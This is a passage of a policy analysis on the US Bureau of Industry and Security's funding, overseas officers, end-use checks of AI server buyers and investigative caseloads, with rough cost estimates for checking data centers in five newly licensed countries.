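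BIS will therefore probably get a large increase, but perhaps not for months. As of November 30, none of the 12 annual spending bills had become law, and the Senate had not passed any of them, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. The White House has suggested extending temporary funding through March 31, while some Democrats want it to end in February (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). Temporary funding normally continues at the previous year's rate. The White House has asked for exceptions for programs including submarines, missile defense and NASA's moon program, but Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) mentions none for BIS. If Congress agrees to March 31, BIS will spend half the fiscal year at the 2026 level and have six months left to recruit for 370 new enforcement positions. Democrats will also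 control both chambers from January and could renegotiate the amounts.

### How many officers are abroad

In mid-2025 BIS had 12 export control officers overseas, a number it called "far too few to enforce export controls worldwide." It wanted to add 18 in fiscal 2026, for a total of 30. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that the 2027 request would raise the number of enforcement officials "stationed overseas from 25 to 65."

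It is unclear whether 25 officials were at their posts in July. The word "stationed" suggests that they were, but Kessler gave the figure right after comparing 299 enforcement positions with 669, and those are positions Congress funds whether or not BIS has filled them. BIS would also have had to move quickly. In February it had only recently received its 2026 money, and choosing an officer, arranging a place at an embassy and getting the host government's agreement usually takes months. The more cautious reading is that BIS had funding for 25 officers in July but fewer at work.

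In 2025, the 12 officers were posted in Beijing, Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore, Taipei, Dubai, Istanbul, Frankfurt, Helsinki and Ottawa. Of the five countries that BIS added to its license requirements in November 2026, only Singapore had an officer. An officer there can reach Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta or Bangkok in a few hours, but the only post in the Americas was in Canada, far from Brazil.

### Checks per officer

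BIS completed 1,033 end-use checks in fiscal 2013 and 1,509 in fiscal 2023, according to GAO. The 2026 budget request lists a little over 1,440, apparently for fiscal 2024. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* gives the latest total, 1,840 checks in 73 countries.

BIS attributes about 88 percent of its 1,840 checks in 2025, or about 1,620, to officers posted abroad. That is about 135 for each of the 12 officers, or roughly one every day and a half in a year of about 220 working days. The average may be lower if more officers arrived before the fiscal year ended in September. Special agents based in the United States also make checks, mostly in places that no officer covers, and embassy staff sometimes help.

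Even 135 checks is a lot for someone who also works with host governments and covers several countries. Checking a single machine in a nearby workshop takes far less time than checking a data center, so the number of checks is a poor measure of how well BIS could verify a data center.

Only 54 of the 1,840 checks took place before BIS decided on a license. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025, so it made roughly one pre-license check for every 565 applications. BIS doesn't need to make a check for every application, since many involve familiar buyers or less sensitive goods. But the new license requirement in Southeast Asia will lose much of its value unless BIS makes pre-license checks far more often for buyers of AI servers than for other buyers.

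### What yearly checks in the five countries would take

The number of licensed buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil is the main unknown, because the requirement has existed only since November 19, 2026. The table below therefore uses three guesses. It also compares two kinds of check. A quick check takes as much of an officer's time as the average check in fiscal 2025. A thorough check rests on these assumptions:

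- BIS visits each licensed buyer once a year, at one site.
- Two people go, one to inspect the hardware and one to read the contracts and usage logs.
- Each spends four working days on the check, including preparation, travel and the report.
- Each has 220 working days a year and does nothing else.

A thorough check then takes eight working days of staff time, so one full-time person can do the equivalent of 27.5 a year.

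| Licensed buyers | Staff for quick checks | Staff for thorough checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4 |
| 300 | 2 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 36 |

In the middle case, thorough checks would take 11 officials, almost half of the 25 that Kessler counted worldwide. With 1,000 buyers, they would take 36, more than the current total. If BIS had the 65 officials it has requested, it could manage with 11 on these checks, but assigning 36 would leave few for China, the Gulf, India and Russia's neighbors.

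Some of the assumptions understate the work BIS would face. An operator may keep its servers in several rented buildings, as Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary does, and suspicious results need a second visit. The estimate also leaves out American-owned buyers, which need no license. But BIS could save time by visiting the largest buyers every year and only a random sample of the rest. If it visited 50 large buyers and a fifth of the other 250, the middle case would need 100 thorough checks and four people.

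The 2026 request included $19.5 million for overseas enforcement, or about $650,000 for each of the 30 officers planned. At that rate, 11 people would cost about $7 million a year and 36 would cost about $23 million, which is about an eighth of the increase that BIS wants for enforcement. One thorough check would cost about $24,000, less than a tenth of the price of a single server with eight H100s. These figures are rough because the $19.5 million may include other expenses or cover only part of a year for some officers.

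### Cases per agent

Investigations need far more people than checks do. The summary of the 2026 request gives an average of 26 cases and 19 leads per agent, while the detailed justification gives 23 cases per field agent without explaining the difference. Agents who do similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), part of the Department of Homeland Security, typically have 6 to 10 cases.

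BIS made this comparison while asking for money, and it counts cases without accounting for how much work each takes. An FBI case might involve a long undercover operation, while some of BIS's cases may be waiting for a document. But differences in counting probably can't explain a gap of more than two to one. The gap is also consistent with investigations usually taking four to five years.

BIS said that 193 more agents would bring its average down to between 6 and 10 cases per agent. The same request puts the number of its criminal investigators at about 150. If each has 23 cases, there are 3,450 cases, or about ten for each of 343 agents. BIS would therefore just reach the top of its range if the new agents opened no new cases. They presumably would open some, because BIS also argued that heavy workloads keep its agents from pursuing many possible violations.

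Congress funded only a fraction of that increase. For fiscal 2027, BIS wants another 290 agents, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. If Congress agrees, and if all 52 enforcement positions added since 2024 are agents, BIS would have about 490 agents, with about seven of the same 3,450 cases each.

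The long investigations can also run into the five-year limit for bringing export control cases, for example when one opens a year after the shipment and takes four years. Peters, who runs Export Enforcement, has urged Congress to extend the limit to ten years, according to Mondaq. The change would cost almost nothing, and without it, the new agents could finish some investigations too late to bring a case.

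### GAO's findings and what followed

GAO could not tell whether BIS was asking for the right number of people. BIS last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016. The plan was supposed to guide five years of budgets, starting with fiscal 2018, but none of BIS's budget requests for those years mentioned it. BIS could not say whether it had used the plan, because the employees who worked on it had left. Officials told GAO that unpredictable funding discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead.

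BIS gave GAO a March 2024 workload assessment that called for more enforcement and technical staff. BIS described a model that forecast demand and identified gaps, but did not include the model in the material it supplied. The growth in checks and license applications shows that BIS is busier, but not how many hours each task takes. The requests for 193 agents in 2026 and 290 in 2027 may be reasonable, but outsiders therefore cannot check them.

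At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of BIS's 585 funded positions, about 9 percent, were vacant, and the vacancies were spread evenly among its main offices. That rate is not extraordinary, but it means BIS does not fill positions as soon as they are funded. BIS has managed a smaller expansion before. After Russia invaded Ukraine, it used emergency money to create 57 temporary positions, and it later moved 56 of the people in them into vacant permanent jobs.

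The scattered records that GAO criticized also waste reviewers' time. BIS processes applications in an unclassified system and sends them to the other departments through a classified system run by the Defense Department. Reports on the reliability of foreign buyers are on a separate classified website, and some documents go by classified email. Officials at the other departments said they had sometimes recommended denying a license just to trigger the dispute process, which would let them see the full file. BIS accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, including those for a long-term workforce plan and better access to information.

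The public record since then contains little about staffing. BIS's annual report describes a "major ramp-up" in enforcement personnel in 2026 but gives no number of hires, departures or vacancies. Kessler's figure of 299 enforcement positions does not show how many people BIS employs.

BIS took an average of 62 days to process a license application in calendar 2025, compared with 60 in 2024, despite a 43-day government shutdown in late 2025. Licensing therefore does not seem to have collapsed overall. But BIS processed about 30,500 applications, a fifth fewer than in fiscal 2023, so the average might have been expected to fall. The average also covers all goods, which makes it a poor guide to AI chips, whose buyers need closer scrutiny.

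A third funding lapse of 2026 could start on December 12, while companies in five countries are filing their first license applications. If Commerce and the other departments furlough reviewers, reviews could take longer, and a data center with large Chinese customers could miss its February 17 deadline for a license.

BIS asked for $3.5 million in fiscal 2025 to begin modernizing its computer systems. Congress kept the bureau's total budget flat that year, and in its 2026 request BIS sought increases only for enforcement agents and officers and for engineers. It has made small improvements to its systems as money allowed. In May 2026 the Commerce Department OIG was still urging BIS to modernize its end-use checks, which rely on manual searches. Better software for matching names and addresses would cost much less than 290 agents and could help agents decide where to look.

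### Whether enforcement pays for itself

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Peters (2026) had told another House subcommittee in February that Export Enforcement had a budget of $87 million in fiscal 2025 and generated $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution.

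The claim looks much weaker one year earlier:

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $86 million | $87 million |
| Civil penalties | Over $6.5 million | $108 million |
| Criminal fines | Nearly $5 million | $84 million |
| Forfeitures | Nearly $3 million | $82 million |
| Restitution | Over $15 million | $5 million |

Restitution goes to victims, so it should not count as income for the government. Without it, enforcement brought in over $3 for each dollar of its budget in 2025 but only about 17 cents in 2024. (BIS often cites calendar years instead, in which the total rose from $16 million to $324 million.)

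A few large cases can explain the difference between the two years better than extra staff, since the enforcement budget hardly changed. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to a $95 million civil penalty for exports to Chinese parties on the Entity List. That was 88 percent of the year's civil penalties. Since investigations take years, most of the work behind the 2025 total must have happened earlier, some of it probably under the previous administration.

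Penalties also look likely to exceed enforcement spending in fiscal 2026. In February BIS announced a $252 million settlement with the chipmaking equipment company Applied Materials over exports to a company on the Entity List. The settlement is about twice the year's enforcement budget. BIS described it as the legal maximum, which is twice the value of the transactions, so the shipments were worth about $126 million. BIS also reached a $36 million settlement with the German engineering company Bosch.

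BIS claims that each special agent has generated an average of more than $3.3 million a year in penalties since 2012. At that rate, 150 agents would have generated nearly $500 million in 2025, far more than BIS reported. Earlier cases must be raising the average, above all the penalties of $1.19 billion against the Chinese telecom company ZTE and $300 million against the hard drive maker Seagate.

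Lutnick's claim is about new agents, so even a reliable average would not settle it. The 2027 request would add $179 million a year to the enforcement budget. To cover that, BIS would need an additional case as large as the one against Applied Materials about every 17 months. There may be that many, but current agents have probably given priority to the largest cases they know about, so the next 290 agents would tend to get smaller ones. The new agents would also need several years to finish their first investigations, and taxpayers would pay their salaries in the meantime.

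Judging enforcement by its income has a more basic problem. If BIS needed to earn back its budget, its agents would have a reason to prefer cases against large American companies that can pay, such as Cadence and Applied Materials. A front company in Bangkok that sends servers to China may have no money and no assets in the United States, although violations of that kind may put more AI chips in China. Successful deterrence would also reduce fines. Lutnick's argument is useful for persuading a budget committee, but the number of servers that are not diverted would be a better measure, if BIS could estimate it.

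Peters also wants Congress to raise the maximum civil penalty. He compared the fixed maximum of about $374,000 for a violation of the EAR with about $1.2 million under the rules for arms exports. For a large sale of AI servers, though, the maximum is twice the value of the sale. Only raising that multiple would increase the penalty a server maker could face for such a sale, and neither change would deter a shell company.

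### Money, policy and consent

The argument that money is the main limit has support inside and outside the government. Kessler told Congress that the enforcement unit "should be orders of magnitude larger". The 2027 request would make it only a little more than twice as large. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to Congress in April that AI had greatly expanded BIS's task and that the bureau faced well-resourced networks skilled at evading controls. It praised the 2026 increase and asked for more.

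The caseload figures support this view for investigations. One agent cannot properly investigate 23 cases under any policy, and leads from informants, location checks or host governments are of little use if nobody has time to read them. BIS also has only a few officers covering countries where one buyer can order more than a thousand servers.

Money had little to do with many of the decisions that shaped the AI chip trade, including the choice not to enforce the worldwide license requirement of January 2025 and the approval of chip sales to China.

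BIS added 465 parties to the Entity List in 2023 and 142 in 2025. It then added none for more than a year, until it listed Megaspeed, even though Congress had increased its budget in the meantime. Preparing a listing takes analysts and the agreement of other departments, but not hundreds of agents. In September 2025, BIS also issued a rule that extended the restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, which would have made it harder for them to buy through subsidiaries with new names. BIS suspended the rule until November 9, 2026, as part of a trade truce with China.

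Trade talks can also help enforcement. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that export controls were already part of US–China negotiations when Kessler defended the 2026 request in June 2025. According to the annual report, the administration has signed trade agreements that oblige other countries to align with American controls and cooperate on enforcement. These agreements might improve checks in Southeast Asia more than several new officers would, if they include the right to enter a warehouse at short notice. But the administration may hesitate to punish a country, or a company important to that country, while negotiating a larger deal.

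A larger budget would not remove the limits that host governments set on end-use checks. Even if BIS sent 20 officers to Beijing, they would still have to wait for the commerce ministry's permission before each visit. But permission achieves little if BIS doesn't follow through, as with the verifications in China and Hong Kong that its managers left open.

BIS completed about 28 percent more checks in fiscal 2025 than in the year before on the same total budget, which also casts some doubt on the view that funding matters most. Either BIS became more efficient, or it gave checks priority over other work, or the visits became shorter. The first two explanations would mean that management matters as much as funding. If the visits became shorter, the higher total would not be much of an achievement.

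The shortage of money is probably the most serious constraint on BIS's investigations, but not on its checks of AI data centers. A thorough annual program of checks in the five countries might cost between $3 million and $23 million, and BIS could pay for the smaller version from its present budget. Choosing which buyers to check and getting their governments' consent would matter more than the amount spent.

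BIS's capacity may prove most strained in licensing. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* points out that the 2027 request focuses almost entirely on enforcement rather than licensing support. The 38 engineers the request would add to Export Administration would mainly help agents with technical judgments and court testimony. BIS had planned to save licensing staff time by dropping unnecessary license requirements, but about seven months after it submitted the request, the November rule added five countries and a separate license for data centers with large Chinese customers.

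The officials who review license applications also decide whether an officer visits a buyer before the chips ship, so a shortage of reviewers would also weaken those checks. In fiscal 2024, Export Administration cost about $340,000 per position. At that rate, 20 more licensing officers would cost about $7 million, roughly a third of the $20 million BIS has requested to expand its tariff work.
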